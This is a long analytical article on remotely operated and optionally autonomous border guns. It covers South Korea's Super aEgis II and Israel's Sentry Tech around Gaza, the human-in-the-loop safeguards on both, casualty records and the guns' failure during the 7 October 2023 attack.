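The Super aEgis II has a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun, whereas the SGR-A1 usually carried a light one. Armies also use the 12.7 mm calibre against vehicles. New Atlas' *South Korea's autonomous robot gun turrets* reported after the fair that buyers could fit a 40 mm grenade launcher or surface-to-air missiles instead. A gyroscope corrects the aim when recoil pushes the gun off target, so the turret can also ride on a moving vehicle. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* says the mount weighs 120 kg without the weapon and is just under 80 cm high. It can turn a full circle in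 six seconds.

An operator sets up the gun by drawing a virtual perimeter around the area it will guard. The cameras search that area for human-sized shapes, with an advertised range of 3 km by day and 2.2 km by night. When the software finds one, the turret locks on and follows it, a laser measures the distance, and the operator gets an alert and a picture.

A warning then goes out through a directional loudspeaker that can supposedly reach someone 3 km away. Sound takes almost nine seconds to travel that far, so the operator has to wait to see whether the person reacts. If the person keeps coming and the operator decides to shoot, the operator types a password to unlock the gun, then gives a separate manual command to fire.

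The password controls who can use the gun, while the manual command is the decision to shoot a particular person. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe both steps but do not say how long the gun stays unlocked. If an operator can enter the password once at the start of a shift, the need for a manual command is the only thing that keeps the gun from firing for the rest of that shift.

The time it takes to type a password matters little when the target is on foot. According to StrategyPage (2020), the gun can hit an individual at about 2 km. A person detected at 3 km by day would need around 12 minutes to walk into that range. At night the margin is only 200 metres, which would take two to three minutes to walk. A car at 60 km/h would cover it in 12 seconds, but would then still be 2 km from the gun.

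A mass attack would be harder to handle. StrategyPage reports that each operator looks after several turrets, and one person could not judge a dozen intruders in different places at once. US Army testers raised a similar problem with Spider after it lost its override mode.

### Evidence for the autonomous mode

DODAAM's public descriptions of the mode stayed fairly consistent over time. New Atlas reported in 2010 that the turret could work in a "fully autonomous mode" or a manual one. Army Guide classes the product as a remote-controlled weapon station but lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among its features. The engineers spoke to the BBC in 2015, two years after the campaign against killer robots began, so the company had little to gain from inventing a mode that it said nobody wanted.

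But these reports probably all go back to DODAAM. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe three settings in the revised gun, with a human in, on or out of the loop, but they cite Parkin's article for them and so add no independent confirmation. StrategyPage, which gives no sources, reports that DODAAM and the South Korean military tested the gun extensively in autonomous mode. The result it mentions, that the sensors detected people up to 3 km away, doesn't show whether the gun then fired.

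No outside observer seems to have published an account of the gun picking out a human target and firing without a command. The engineers' account is still believable, because a turret that can already find a person, aim and keep its aim needs only a small software addition to shoot. Customers worried about the far harder problem of building a gun that shoots only the right people.

Some descriptions of the mode are careless. New Atlas wrote that the gun would be "firing first and asking questions later", although DODAAM had given it a speech interface for questioning and warning people before it fired. Cleary's video report *New Machine Gun Kills from 2 Miles* claims that the system "requires no human presence" and then that operators control it from a distant room. Cleary probably meant that nobody has to stand beside the gun, which is true of any remote weapon station.

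### What the customers were afraid of

It is unclear when DODAAM added the safeguards. In 2010, New Atlas mentioned a manual mode and exports to the United Arab Emirates. DODAAM may have changed the design before the fair, or the early model may have had a simple manual option and buyers may later have wanted a password added. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that "prospective users" asked for the changes, which suggests that the requests came before the sales.

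Buyers had a practical reason to worry, apart from any moral one. The people most likely to cross the cameras' view at an air base are its own guards, mechanics and delivery drivers, and a gun that recognises only that a target is human would endanger them. The mines on the East German border had similarly injured many of the soldiers who guarded it.

If buyers asked for a human trigger mainly to protect their own employees, their demand for it gives intruders and lost civilians limited protection. The owner of an empty strip of land that no employee enters would have less reason to ask for one.

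DODAAM also tried to improve the gun's ability to recognise people. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the gun could sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and that the company was working on an update to tell friend from foe by uniform. The explosives claim is doubtful at long range. Army Guide lists the gun's sensors as a thermal camera, a colour camera, a laser illuminator and a laser range finder. A thermal camera might show a cold object under a shirt from nearby, but is unlikely to from 2 km. Recognising uniforms would mainly protect the owner's soldiers. It would not help a farmer without a uniform, and an infiltrator in a stolen one might get through.

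### Sales in the Gulf and confusion in Korea

The BBC article reports DODAAM's 2015 claims that its guns protected air bases in the UAE, the royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar. Neither government appears to have confirmed this. Boulanin and Verbruggen's map of countries with such guns marks both countries as "allegedly" using them. StrategyPage reports that people had entered the closed zones around exported guns a few times, but that it was unclear whether a gun in automatic mode had ever hit anyone.

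StrategyPage also claims that the South Korean army bought most of the guns for the DMZ. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that none has ever stood there, and Army Technology calls deployment there unconfirmed. StrategyPage's record on this gun is poor. It dates the launch to 2015, but StrategyPage (2011) had already reported the turrets on the border. The 2011 report also says that the South Korean towers used 5.56 mm machine guns, though some reportedly had 12.7 mm ones. The SGR-A1 uses the smaller calibre, which makes it more likely that StrategyPage confused the two weapons.

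An exchange of fire on 3 May 2020 shows how hard it is to tell which gun is installed where. North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post inside the DMZ. At 7:56 that morning a battalion commander, alerted on his way to work, ordered his troops to fire back. From 8:01 to 8:04 they tried to fire a K-6, a South Korean 12.7 mm machine gun, by remote control from the command room, according to Asia Business Daily. Three emergency attempts to fix the gun failed. The military found that its firing pin had broken.

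StrategyPage identified the faulty weapon as a Super aEgis II, but Asia Business Daily's account of the failure doesn't name a manufacturer. StrategyPage also suggested that the sensors might have found nobody to shoot at, though the broken pin is a better explanation. Whoever made the mount, the incident proves that South Korea had a remotely fired heavy machine gun inside the zone in 2020. A commander gave the order to fire it, so a human was in the loop.

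Parkin's article wrongly states that the two Koreas never signed a ceasefire. The 1953 armistice was a ceasefire, although South Korea's government refused to sign it and the UN Command signed for the allied side. The two countries lack a peace treaty, as AFP's *UN says both Koreas broke armistice in DMZ shooting* (2020) explains. The armistice still applies, and after investigating the May 2020 shooting, the United Nations Command (2020) concluded that both sides had violated it.

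Little is known about the gun since then. An undated directory entry, Craft.co's *DoDaam Systems*, lists the company as active and privately owned, with headquarters in Daejeon. It lists submarine simulators, flight recorders, surveillance systems and robots among the company's products, but does not mention the Super aEgis II by name. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* reports that the armed forces of both countries have ordered the Bullfrog, a newer American gun. They may want it for different work, so the order does not prove that they have abandoned DODAAM's gun.

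### Checking a setting from outside

DODAAM told the BBC that it builds to its customers' specifications. In this case the customers wanted a person to decide whether to fire, so the company changed the gun. The revised gun kept a setting with no human in the loop, which made the human trigger optional. StrategyPage reports that DODAAM can also alter most of the safety features on request, so that the gun fires when its software detects a person.

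DODAAM's assurance that every user kept a human in the loop has limits too. The company would know how it had set up each gun before delivery, but not necessarily how an air base in the Gulf had configured it a year later, unless DODAAM's own technicians still maintained the system.

An inspector who visited the base would learn little about whether the gun needs a human command to fire. An operator at a screen might be there to give that command or only to stop the gun, and a demonstration would show only that day's setting. The inspector could confirm from the software that an autonomous mode exists, but DODAAM already admits this, and the owner could change the setting after the inspector left.

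Guns designed for use against drones and missiles make this harder, because they usually have selectable modes. South Korea's new L-CIWS, a rapid-fire gun meant to shoot down drones and rockets, lets operators choose between automatic, semi-automatic and manual modes, according to Fox and Lion's *LIG D&A unveils AI Gatling gun for drones and rockets* (2026). A gun sold for use against objects may also work against people, as TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) points out about the Bullfrog, which its maker markets as an anti-drone weapon.

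Records would be more useful than a visit. A system that requires a password and a manual command could log who entered each one and when, alongside the camera footage. After a shooting, investigators could check the log for a command before the first shot. A missing command would suggest that the gun had fired by itself. This check would require the owner to hand over an unedited log, and an army that had broken its own rules would have good reason to refuse.

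Changing the design would offer stronger assurance. The US Army removed the override from Spider, whereas DODAAM kept its gun's autonomous mode and let the customer choose. A manufacturer could go further and put a physical switch in the firing circuit. An operator would have to hold the switch down for every burst, and the software could not close it. An inspector could trace the wiring without having to trust the software. The owner could still bypass the switch, but only by rewiring the gun, and a seal on the casing could show that someone had opened it.

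## Israel's remotely operated guns around Gaza, 2007 to 2023

Unlike South Korea, Israel has acknowledged killing people with its border guns. Soldiers fire the guns on the Gaza fence from control rooms a few kilometres away. Rafael, a state-owned arms company, developed the guns and sells them as Sentry Tech. The Israeli army calls the system Roeh-Yoreh, Hebrew for "sees-shoots", and English-language reports call it See-Shoot, Spot and Strike, or Spot and Shoot.

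### Towers, cables and control rooms

Israel withdrew its troops and settlers from Gaza in 2005. Before the withdrawal, Gabi Ashkenazi, then the army's outgoing deputy chief of staff, explained that the army would have less ground in which to stop an attacker. It planned to use live pictures to "transform depth, which we'll lack, into time", as Opall-Rome (2007) reported in *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*. Seeing attackers earlier would help make up for the lost ground.

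Sentry Tech added guns to the cameras and other sensors already on the fence. According to StrategyPage, each gun sits in a pillbox or on a tower about 5 metres tall and 2 metres across, under an armoured cover that opens on an operator's command. A fibre-optic cable connects the gun to the control room. When a ground sensor, a radar or a drone picks something up, the operator can turn the gun's own camera towards the spot, then track the target and fire. Rafael based the gun on its Samson mount, which armies also fit to vehicles.

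Soldiers using Sentry Tech seem to have done much of the detection by eye, although Boulanin and Verbruggen credited the system with detecting people automatically. Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010) describes six women aged 18 and 19 watching black-and-white screens in the command centre at Kissufim and switching to radar when fog made the screens useless.

Published ranges vary partly because the towers had different guns. Some had a 12.7 mm machine gun with a range of 2,000 metres and others a 7.62 mm gun with a range of 800 metres, according to StrategyPage (2010). Defense News, which published Opall-Rome's article, reported that the heavier gun could enforce a no-go zone nearly 1,500 metres deep, and that the army was considering anti-tank missiles to extend it to several kilometres. Along a border of 50 to 60 km, most of the guns would be far out of range of any one intruder, so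 TRT World is wrong to claim that the whole chain can aim at one.

The number of guns is less certain. The 2007 plan called for a pillbox every few hundred metres, which would have taken well over a hundred. By July 2010 Haaretz was describing a tower every few kilometres, and StrategyPage estimated that 16 or 17 could cover the whole border. Noah Shachtman's 2007 article for Wired, which a website later reposted as *Wouldn't you just love for them to be your neighbor?* (2009), gives the cost as nearly $4 million. That is a believable price for 17 towers, at roughly $240,000 each, but a hundred towers would have cost under $40,000 each, which is implausibly low. The price may have covered only a first batch, but the smaller number of towers fits the evidence better.

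Most accounts date the system to 2007, when the army announced it and began using parts of it. Officials expected to finish by the end of that summer, but in March 2008 Greenberg reported in *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* that only one system was in place, north of Gaza, and that the army had not yet declared it operational. Regular use probably began later in 2008. The army kept adding guns, including one at Netiv Ha'asara. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF installs remote-controlled automatic fire system near Gaza* called that gun "automatic", although soldiers had to activate it. By November 2022 Israel also had remotely operated guns in the West Bank, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022).

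### From a figure on the screen to a shot

The most detailed description of an engagement comes from "Lethal joysticks", a Haaretz magazine article that Bresheeth (2010) reposted. The army let the reporter watch a training course and interview operators and officers.

A lookout watches one block of land for months and gets to know the people who live and work there. If someone worries her, she judges from their walk and what they are carrying whether they might be an attacker. The army calls this "incriminating". Her shift commander looks at the screen and, if she agrees there is an incident, reports it to the battalion's operations room.

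The battalion commander or his deputy then decides whether to use the gun, often after coming in to look at the picture himself. A qualified operator takes her seat at the gun controls, on a low platform, only when he gives the order. She presses a button to open the dome on the tower. Sometimes the commander stops there, hoping that the sight of the gun will be enough, and sometimes he has her fire near the person as a warning. If he wants the person shot, she aims with a joystick and presses another button. An officer in the next room controls one of the gun's two safety catches, so she cannot fire on her own.

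The system has humans in the loop, and several people have to agree before the gun can fire, but their judgments aren't independent. Major Uri Avital, who headed the professional department of the Field Intelligence Corps, said that the lookout was "the professional, the authority" on whether a figure was holding a weapon. A commander who looks at the same screen after an experienced lookout has told him she sees a weapon is likely to see one too.

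Getting permission took less than two minutes. In that time, a person walking at a normal pace covers about 170 metres, but someone running could cross 300 metres and reach the fence. A commander who wanted time to decide therefore had a reason to treat people as suspects while they were still far away. This turned depth into time, as Ashkenazi had described, but the depth was now on the Gaza side.

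### What officials said about removing the person

The 2007 reports suggested that the army meant to keep a person in the loop only at first. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* said the guns still needed a human to fire them "for now". The statements behind these reports do not clearly announce a plan for guns that fire by themselves, though many later writers have treated them as if they did.

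In Opall-Rome's article, her source says that the army ultimately wanted "a truly closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system", which the source explains as all the systems working together on a single network. She also writes that a commanding officer would have to approve each shot until the army's leaders fully trusted the sensors and the young soldiers at the screens had enough training. Read literally, this means that the army would then drop the officer's approval but still have a soldier push the button.

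Shachtman glossed "closed-loop" as "no human intervention required". He may have understood the planners correctly, since engineers normally use the term for a system that corrects itself without an operator. But his gloss spread more widely than the original wording. In August 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the General Assembly that there were future plans for a system that would need no human to identify, target or kill, citing Shachtman's article among his sources. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), a Geneva Academy study of autonomous weapons and human rights law, also quotes Shachtman's gloss.

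No public evidence shows that Israel took the later step on the Gaza fence. Three years after the announcement, the army still required an officer's approval and also had an officer hold a safety catch. Alston wrote that nobody had yet used an armed robot with more than partial automation against a target. Brehm found in 2017 that a human still pulled the trigger. Soldiers controlled a camera and a machine gun near Nahal Oz from a room a couple of miles away, according to a photograph caption in Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016).

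This account relies on what the army chose to show visitors. Still, the army had little to gain from secretly removing the human operator, because the delay was in getting permission to fire, and a commander could shorten that with a standing order, without changing the software.

### The women at the controls

In 2010 Sentry Tech was the only weapon in the Israeli army operated solely by women. The army attributed this to manpower. In *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* (Cook, 2010), Shlomo Brom, a retired general, said that the army was short of men for combat units and that young women could do this job without breaking the taboo on women risking their lives. Most operators were conscripts aged 19 or 20. They needed at least a year's experience as lookouts in the Gaza area, followed by a one-week course that included a two-day psychological workshop on stress and fear.

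Shir Chekhov, 19, told Haaretz that the work felt different from surveillance "when you can also kill the terrorist". Bar Keren, 20, who served at Kissufim, called the chance to be the one who fires "very alluring", but said that not everyone wanted the job and that it was not easy to pick up something like a PlayStation joystick and kill. She stressed that she could only make a recommendation and that the battalion commander made the decision. Operators could hear the gunfire through an audio link.

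Alston had warned the previous month of a "PlayStation mentality to killing". Colonel Tal Braun, who commanded the Field Intelligence School, said he did not want the women to feel that way, and Avital said he had never seen one of them gloat over a kill. An operator who has watched the same fields for a year and recognizes some of the people in them is in some ways less detached than an artillery crew that never sees its target.

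Braun added, as a sign of good preparation, that no graduate of the course had failed to shoot when the task required it. It could also mean that few operators felt able to object once a senior officer had made the decision. The army had invited the reporter who interviewed the women, so they were unlikely to include anyone with serious doubts. The army had only recently decided to have mental health officers follow up with operators after the course, which suggests that it expected the work to distress some of them.

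### A strip without a line

Israel's guns fire over the fence into Gaza, whereas the SM-70s fired over East German ground. The area the army treated as closed was farmland, and Brehm writes that its edge on the Gaza side was not clearly marked or fenced.

Accounts of the no-man's-land's depth varied by source and date. In 2010 Cook described an unmarked area reaching as far as 300 metres from the fence. B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation, reported in 2011 that land up to 1,500 metres from the fence was dangerous to enter, and that this made up about 35% of the land in Gaza suitable for farming. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, based in Gaza, recorded attacks on people up to about 1,500 metres inside the fence. Brehm cites both findings, which don't necessarily contradict Cook, because the army could forbid entry to a narrow strip and still shoot at people well beyond it.

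In 2006, before the army put Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence, B'Tselem raised the suspicion that the army had classified areas near the fence as "killing zones" where soldiers could fire at anyone who entered. The zones therefore predated the guns, which let the army enforce them around the clock without sending out a patrol.

"Nobody has any business approaching our border fence," a senior Israeli official told Defense News in 2007, adding that people well understood the area to be off-limits. Residents knew that going near the fence was dangerous, but they could not know where the danger began. The opening dome gave some warning, and Avital said that Palestinians had learned what came after it, but a person bent over a crop 700 metres away could easily miss the dome opening.

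### Counting the people shot

The army refused to tell Haaretz how many people the guns had shot. By the summer of 2010 several writers had nonetheless published a figure of "dozens", which changed its meaning as it passed from one to the next:

| Published | What the source says of the "dozens" |
|---|---|
| March 2010, Haaretz | Militants hit after the lookouts had identified them |
| March 2010, StrategyPage | Palestinians killed trying to reach the areas that the towers guarded |
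| July 2010, Haaretz magazine | Militants "apparently" shot by the system's operators |
| July 2010, Cook | Palestinians whom the guns had killed, according to Israeli media |
| August 2010, Alston | Alleged terrorists shot with Sentry Tech, citing the March article in Haaretz |

The July article supports an estimate of several dozen people shot in about two years, though even its author was unsure. Nothing supports the claim that these guns alone killed that many. The March article in Haaretz says that lookouts often did the shooting themselves, but they also directed infantry, tanks and helicopters, so some of the people hit after a lookout spotted them must have been hit by other weapons. The article also uses the word "hit", which includes the wounded.

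Only a few incidents are documented individually. According to Alston, the first reported killing seems to have come in December 2008, during Operation Cast Lead, Israel's offensive in Gaza. In the best-known case, in late December 2009, the system fired on four men approaching the northern part of the border, killing two and wounding a third, as Katz (2010) reported in *IDF unveils upgrades to Gaza defences*. The lookouts then called in an attack helicopter, which finished the engagement. The army released video and said it had found a ladder, ropes and explosives, according to Greenberg (2010) in *IDF Unveils Gaza Border Defense System*. This is the army's own account, but the equipment is good evidence that the men meant to cross the fence and attack.

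Alston also says that Sentry Tech killed one person and injured four in March 2010, but the report he cites, from the Israeli news site Ynet, does not support this. Ynet wrote that an "IDF force" had fired on a group near Beit Lahiya, in northern Gaza, and that Palestinian sources could not yet say whether the casualties were farmers or gunmen. It then described an incident some ten days earlier, near Kissufim, in which soldiers had used Roeh-Yoreh and wounded three gunmen. Alston appears to have combined the two incidents. The guns may also have fired near Beit Lahiya, but Ynet did not report this.

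This mistake is easy to make because casualty reports seldom identify the weapon. Israeli forces also mounted 7.62 mm and 12.7 mm machine guns on vehicles, so neither a wound nor a recovered bullet would show that the shot came from an unmanned tower. Witnesses a kilometre away hear gunfire and see someone fall. In the December 2009 case, a gun and a helicopter took part in the same engagement, so a count of the dead could not show how many each had killed. Accounts can disagree even about much larger weapons. After Israeli fire killed a militant near the fence in April 2010, witnesses blamed a tank and a helicopter, while a spokesman for the militants said that troops had crossed into Gaza and killed him there, according to Military Periscope's *Troops Kill Gaza Militant Near Border* (2010).

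The army could settle most of these questions from its own recordings, but it has rarely had to. A 2010 United Nations report found that none of the killings of Palestinian civilians it covered had led to a criminal investigation or to a prosecution for excessive force. That finding was about Israeli forces in general, but it helps explain why there are no court files on the Gaza guns like those that revealed so much about the SM-70.

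The gap matters most for the mass protests at the fence in 2018. Israeli fire killed 31 Palestinians in less than two weeks from late March, according to *Israel confirms video of soldier shooting Palestinian* (Smith, 2018). The video, which dated from the previous December, shows a soldier doing the shooting. The protest deaths should not be attributed to the remote guns without evidence for each one, but the use of those guns can't be ruled out.

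The public record up to 6 October 2023 consists of a handful of incidents and an unofficial estimate from 2010. Nearly all the incidents date from a period of about fifteen months when the system was new and the army was keen to publicise it. The record includes no confirmed case of a Sentry Tech gun killing a civilian. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because the army did not say which deaths the guns had caused and it shot people in a strip where farmers worked.

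### Safer soldiers, and what that was worth

Israel's argument for the guns began with the danger to its own patrols. Soldiers who drive along a fence have to keep to some sort of schedule, and an enemy who learns it can lay a mine or prepare an ambush. In *Remote patrol*, an officer named Goldstein told The Times of Israel that the army no longer routinely sent troops along the southern part of the fence for this reason. Cameras, remotely operated guns and unmanned vehicles took their place. StrategyPage reported that attacks on the fence killed or wounded some soldiers every year.

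The army also made a humanitarian argument, though less often. A frightened soldier on the ground may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. Nobody in the control room is in danger, so the commander can wait, open the dome or fire wide. "We won't fire needlessly," an officer told Greenberg in 2008, and promised that the system would help distinguish attackers from civilians.

Critics answered that the same safety makes it easier to shoot. If nobody on the Israeli side can get hurt, a commander has less reason to avoid a confrontation, and his unit can easily enforce a wide closed zone. The gun's safety could plausibly encourage either restraint or shooting, and which effect is stronger depends on the orders. Operators told to fire only at people carrying weapons could use the extra time a remote gun allows to check for them, but an order to fire at anyone within a set distance would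 give them no reason to check. The army did not publish its rules for opening fire in the strip, so outsiders could not tell how often it used the gun's safety to show restraint.

Haninah Levine, a critic whom Shachtman quoted in 2007, doubted that the guns would work even militarily. Palestinian militants could repeatedly send unarmed people towards the fence until the soldiers learned to ignore the alarms, or they could tunnel under it. In the only known abduction of an Israeli soldier along the Gaza fence since the withdrawal, the attackers had come out of a tunnel well behind the Israeli lines, where a gun facing Gaza was no use.

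Levine objected more broadly to guarding a border with hardly any soldiers on it. The Winograd Commission, which investigated Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon, had identified the withdrawal of troops from exposed positions as a major cause of the army's failures before that war. In 2008 an official told Greenberg that the Gaza system was "not supposed to replace soldiers on the ground". By the time Goldstein spoke to The Times of Israel, it had replaced soldiers along part of the fence, and the army depended on it there until the system collapsed on 7 October 2023.

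## The failure of the Gaza guns on 7 October 2023

Early on 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence in more than a hundred places. They killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took around 250 hostages. Some of Israel's remotely operated guns fired at the attackers but did little to slow them. Within 40 minutes, the fighters had reached the door of one of the border control rooms.

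Most public knowledge of that morning comes from the army's investigation of itself. Its teams carried out 48 inquiries into individual battles and four broader ones, according to Ynetnews' *Inside IDF's secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures*. The army presented its main findings in early 2025 but has not released the written versions, apart from a few battle charts. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, noted that there was still no sign of a state commission of inquiry.

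An army investigating itself has reasons to be lenient, but the colonel who examined the base at Nahal Oz recommended dismissals even though the investigators had orders not to recommend action against individuals. He also had video of almost every moment there, from security cameras, armoured vehicles and the attackers' body cameras. That makes his timeline the most reliable part of the record, although published versions of it differ by a few minutes.

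### Drones, snipers and an uncertain number of guns

The army dates the start of the attack to 6:29, when a rocket barrage sent soldiers into their shelters. Under cover of the rockets, drones dropped explosives on watchtowers and snipers shot at the cameras along the fence. *How Hamas broke through Israel’s border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* (Rubin and Morris, Washington Post) reports these strikes and places them before the breaches. *Courage Under Fire* (Halevy, 2023) places the drones slightly later, after men posing as farmers had blown the first holes in the fence. Halevy is a retired colonel who held commands in border surveillance, but he was not giving a first-hand account. The strikes and the breaches probably overlapped.

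Counts of the drones vary. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that the army's inquiries found 57, along with 3,889 rockets, 114 breaches and some 5,500 infiltrators. Rubin and Morris reported more than 100 drones, citing security experts who had studied footage posted mostly by the attackers. A Bloomberg article in Stars and Stripes says that Hamas used 35 drones of one model in the opening salvo, but it names no source, and the number probably comes from Hamas alone. The army's figure is the best of these because its investigators could compare the attackers' videos with their own recordings, while someone counting from the videos alone may count the same drone twice.

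The army does not seem to have published the number of guns it lost. Halevy wrote that drones disrupted some of the guns and that observers, the lookouts in the control rooms, fired the others. Rubin and Morris also reported that soldiers killed some gunmen with remotely controlled guns, but that hundreds more took their place within minutes. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* and Calcalist's *How Israel’s defense-tech industry rebooted after October 7* (2025) therefore overstate the damage by implying that drones disabled all of the guns. Prothom Alo reported that Hamas released videos of its men firing at the gun posts. The videos prove that Hamas attacked the posts, but not that the guns stopped working, and Hamas had no reason to publish attacks that failed.

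Even undamaged guns would have faced far too many people to stop. With 17 guns, the upper estimate for 2010, each would have faced an average of between six and seven breaches and more than 300 infiltrators over the day. The army had added guns since then, but even with 50, each would have had to stop about 110 people.

### Forty minutes at Nahal Oz

The best-documented control room is the one at Nahal Oz, a base 850 metres from the fence. On 7 October, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, the base had 162 soldiers, about half its weekday number. Half of them were fighters, and a single sentry guarded the base, according to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

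At 6:31 an observer reported the first group nearing the fence. Two minutes later another reported an explosion there. At 6:38 a third reported a large breach about a kilometre from the base, and the observers tried to get a nearby outpost to fire mortars at it. Communication problems and fighting at the outpost prevented this.

*15 minutes that sealed Nahal Oz's fate* (Shoval, 2025) reports that about 65 attackers had reached the camp by 6:45. The observers had therefore given roughly 14 minutes' warning. In a captured document, Hamas had ordered its men to reach the base within 15 minutes, the time it thought a tank would need to get there.

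The BBC's *Six hours for Hamas hand* reports that the army told families an officer in the control room had tried to shoot remotely at people crossing the border. The weapon was probably one of the See-Shoot guns on the fence. A rocket damaged one of the base's observation posts shortly before 6:40. The screens in the control room began to go dark as gunmen shot at the cameras.

Permission may have been another obstacle, if the battalion commander or his deputy still had to approve each use of a gun. On 7 October the deputy commander was in charge of the sector. He left the base by 6:43 to block attackers heading for nearby villages and was shot in the head soon afterwards. Published accounts do not mention whether he had given the control room general permission to fire. Elsewhere, the commander of a mortar section was still asking for permission to fire at 6:49.

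At 7:08 or 7:09 the attackers were at the control room door, and the observers' commander, Captain Shir Eilat, ordered them to abandon their positions. Any guns still working on that stretch then had no operator unless another control room could take them over, and no account mentions one that could.

The army had protected the room against rockets but not against people on foot. Twenty-two soldiers sheltered there and in an adjoining room until about noon, when attackers set the place on fire. Seven escaped, six of them through a bathroom window, and fifteen died. Across the base the attackers killed 53 soldiers and abducted ten, including seven observers.

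### Why so much failed at once

If one gun in a row breaks down, its neighbours can still fire, but they offer no protection against what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event disables all the guns. Suppose that each of four guns independently has a one in ten chance of breaking down in a large attack. The chance of losing all four is then one in 10,000. If one room operates all four, and the enemy has a one in twenty chance of capturing it, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in twenty, and buying more reliable guns would hardly reduce it.

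The Gaza defences had several common causes of this kind. Control rooms stood close to the border, and the same towers carried both guns and cameras. Further back, the whole sector depended on the Gaza Division's headquarters near Re'im. Alon Eviatar, a reserve officer and former member of an intelligence unit, told the Post that attackers completely destroyed the communications there, including the systems that activated the fence sensors. The siege crippled the regional command post and paralysed the military's response, according to *Investigation where was the Israeli military on october 7th* (2023), a New York Times investigation republished by The Irish Times. The army denied rumours that a cyber-attack had caused the blackout.

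Troops at the Zikim training base came under a separate command centre, which the blackout did not affect. Their duty officer reached the brigade commander by radio and phone, and the commander drove there. The troops held the base but lost seven soldiers. Their separate communications let them call for help but may not be what saved the base, since Zikim differed from Nahal Oz in other ways too.

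Backup surveillance was limited because some observation balloons were not working. Globes reported that all three balloons in the area had stopped working weeks before the attack and that repairs were waiting until after the holidays. The army's inquiry into surveillance later found that two of five were out of action, according to Israel National News. The inquiry's count is probably more accurate.

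### Fewer soldiers, and warnings that changed nothing

Soldiers behind the fence are the most important backup for its guns, and the army had been removing them. Amir Tibon, a journalist who moved to Nahal Oz in 2014, recalled that combat units then guarded every community near the border. The army later sent those units to the West Bank. Tibon linked their removal to the new barrier, which Israel completed in December 2021 at a cost of about 3.5 billion shekels ($1 billion). The barrier had an underground wall to block tunnels and a fence full of sensors above ground.

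The army wrongly counted the cameras and guns as replacements for troops, which left it with fewer soldiers to send when the equipment failed. Eyal Hulata, a former head of Israel's National Security Council, said that "the first line of defense became the last line of defense". Each camera or gun may still have been a sensible purchase.

Maya Desiatnik, an observer at Nahal Oz, said that well before the attack she and her colleagues had repeatedly reported people studying the fence with maps and armed groups holding what looked like military drills. Their superiors dismissed these concerns, according to To Vima's *How the massacre of Israeli female soldiers came to symbolize Oct 7*. The army's inquiry found that such reports had reached the division's command, which did not interpret them as preparations for an attack. The BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* found that many soldiers at the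 base had seen suspicious activity, and that some had noticed it stop abruptly in the days before the attack.

A few hours before dawn, the division also received an intelligence alert and ordered the control rooms to scan suspicious buildings in Gaza and the infantry to stay away from the fence. To protect its sources, the army did not pass the warning signs down to the battalions on the border. Its commanders were also thinking about tunnels. Israel National News reported that the chief of staff's first question to the division's commander after the attack began was about a possible tunnel, though Hamas used none.

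In *The October 7 Hamas attack*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, Carchidi (2023) concluded from such facts that the disaster was a human strategic error and not a failure of technology. The cameras and sensors had worked as designed, but the army had relied on them for more than that. This is convincing for the cameras, through which observers saw the attackers coming, but less so for the guns. Israel installed them to stop people at the fence, and a gun that a cheap commercial drone can disable is badly suited to that job. Gal Harari, chief technology officer of the defence ministry's research directorate, also rejects the idea that Israeli technology collapsed against a primitive enemy, but he would not discuss the findings of his directorate's investigation.

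### Would guns that fired by themselves have held?

Some in the arms industry see more autonomy as the answer to 7 October. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has shown the army a border system that combines sensors, drones and ground robots. Its chief executive, Boaz Levy, said that the system drew on the failures of that day and called it "autonomous, innovative, highly survivable", according to Calcalist's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system*. IAI says a small team would run the many autonomous machines through one central control system. People could therefore still approve every strike, but the machines may again depend on one control room.

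For the guns on the fence, the argument is that an intact gun near Nahal Oz could do nothing after 7:09 because its operators had fled or were under attack, but with software that could choose targets, it could have kept firing at the people still coming through. How much this would have helped depends on why each gun stopped firing.

| What stopped the gun | Evidence from 7 October | Would an autonomous mode have helped? |
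|---|---|---|
| A drone damaged the gun | Halevy reports this for some guns | No |
| Gunfire destroyed its camera | Screens at Nahal Oz went dark as gunmen shot the cameras | No, since the software needs a picture too |
| Attackers reached the control room | Nahal Oz, at about 7:09 | Yes, while power and ammunition lasted |
| The link failed but the gun and the room survived | No confirmed case | Yes |
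| Too many people crossed at once | About 5,500 through 114 breaches | Slightly, because the gun would not wait for approval |

Losing its camera could impair an autonomous gun more than a remotely operated one. An operator who loses the gun's video may still have another camera, or a soldier on the radio, to help judge where people are. Software could also use other sensors, but only through the kind of communications link that an autonomous gun is meant to work without.

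If the guns still used their original fibre-optic cables, the loss of radio and telephone towers also may not have disabled them. The capture of control rooms is therefore the strongest argument for autonomy, and it is a good one, because a few guns firing without operators might have killed attackers and delayed others when minutes mattered.

### Whom they would have shot

In the first half hour, nearly everyone running from Gaza towards the fence was an attacker, so a gun with a crude target profile would have hit few wrong targets. Later, people moved in both directions. Two Israeli tanks drove from the base towards the border, as their crews had trained to do, and fought in the fields in between. Abductions from Nahal Oz began around 10:00, and about half of the men who had stormed the base eventually went back to Gaza. A gun that fired at any human figure near the fence could have hit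 hostages, or soldiers trying to rescue them.

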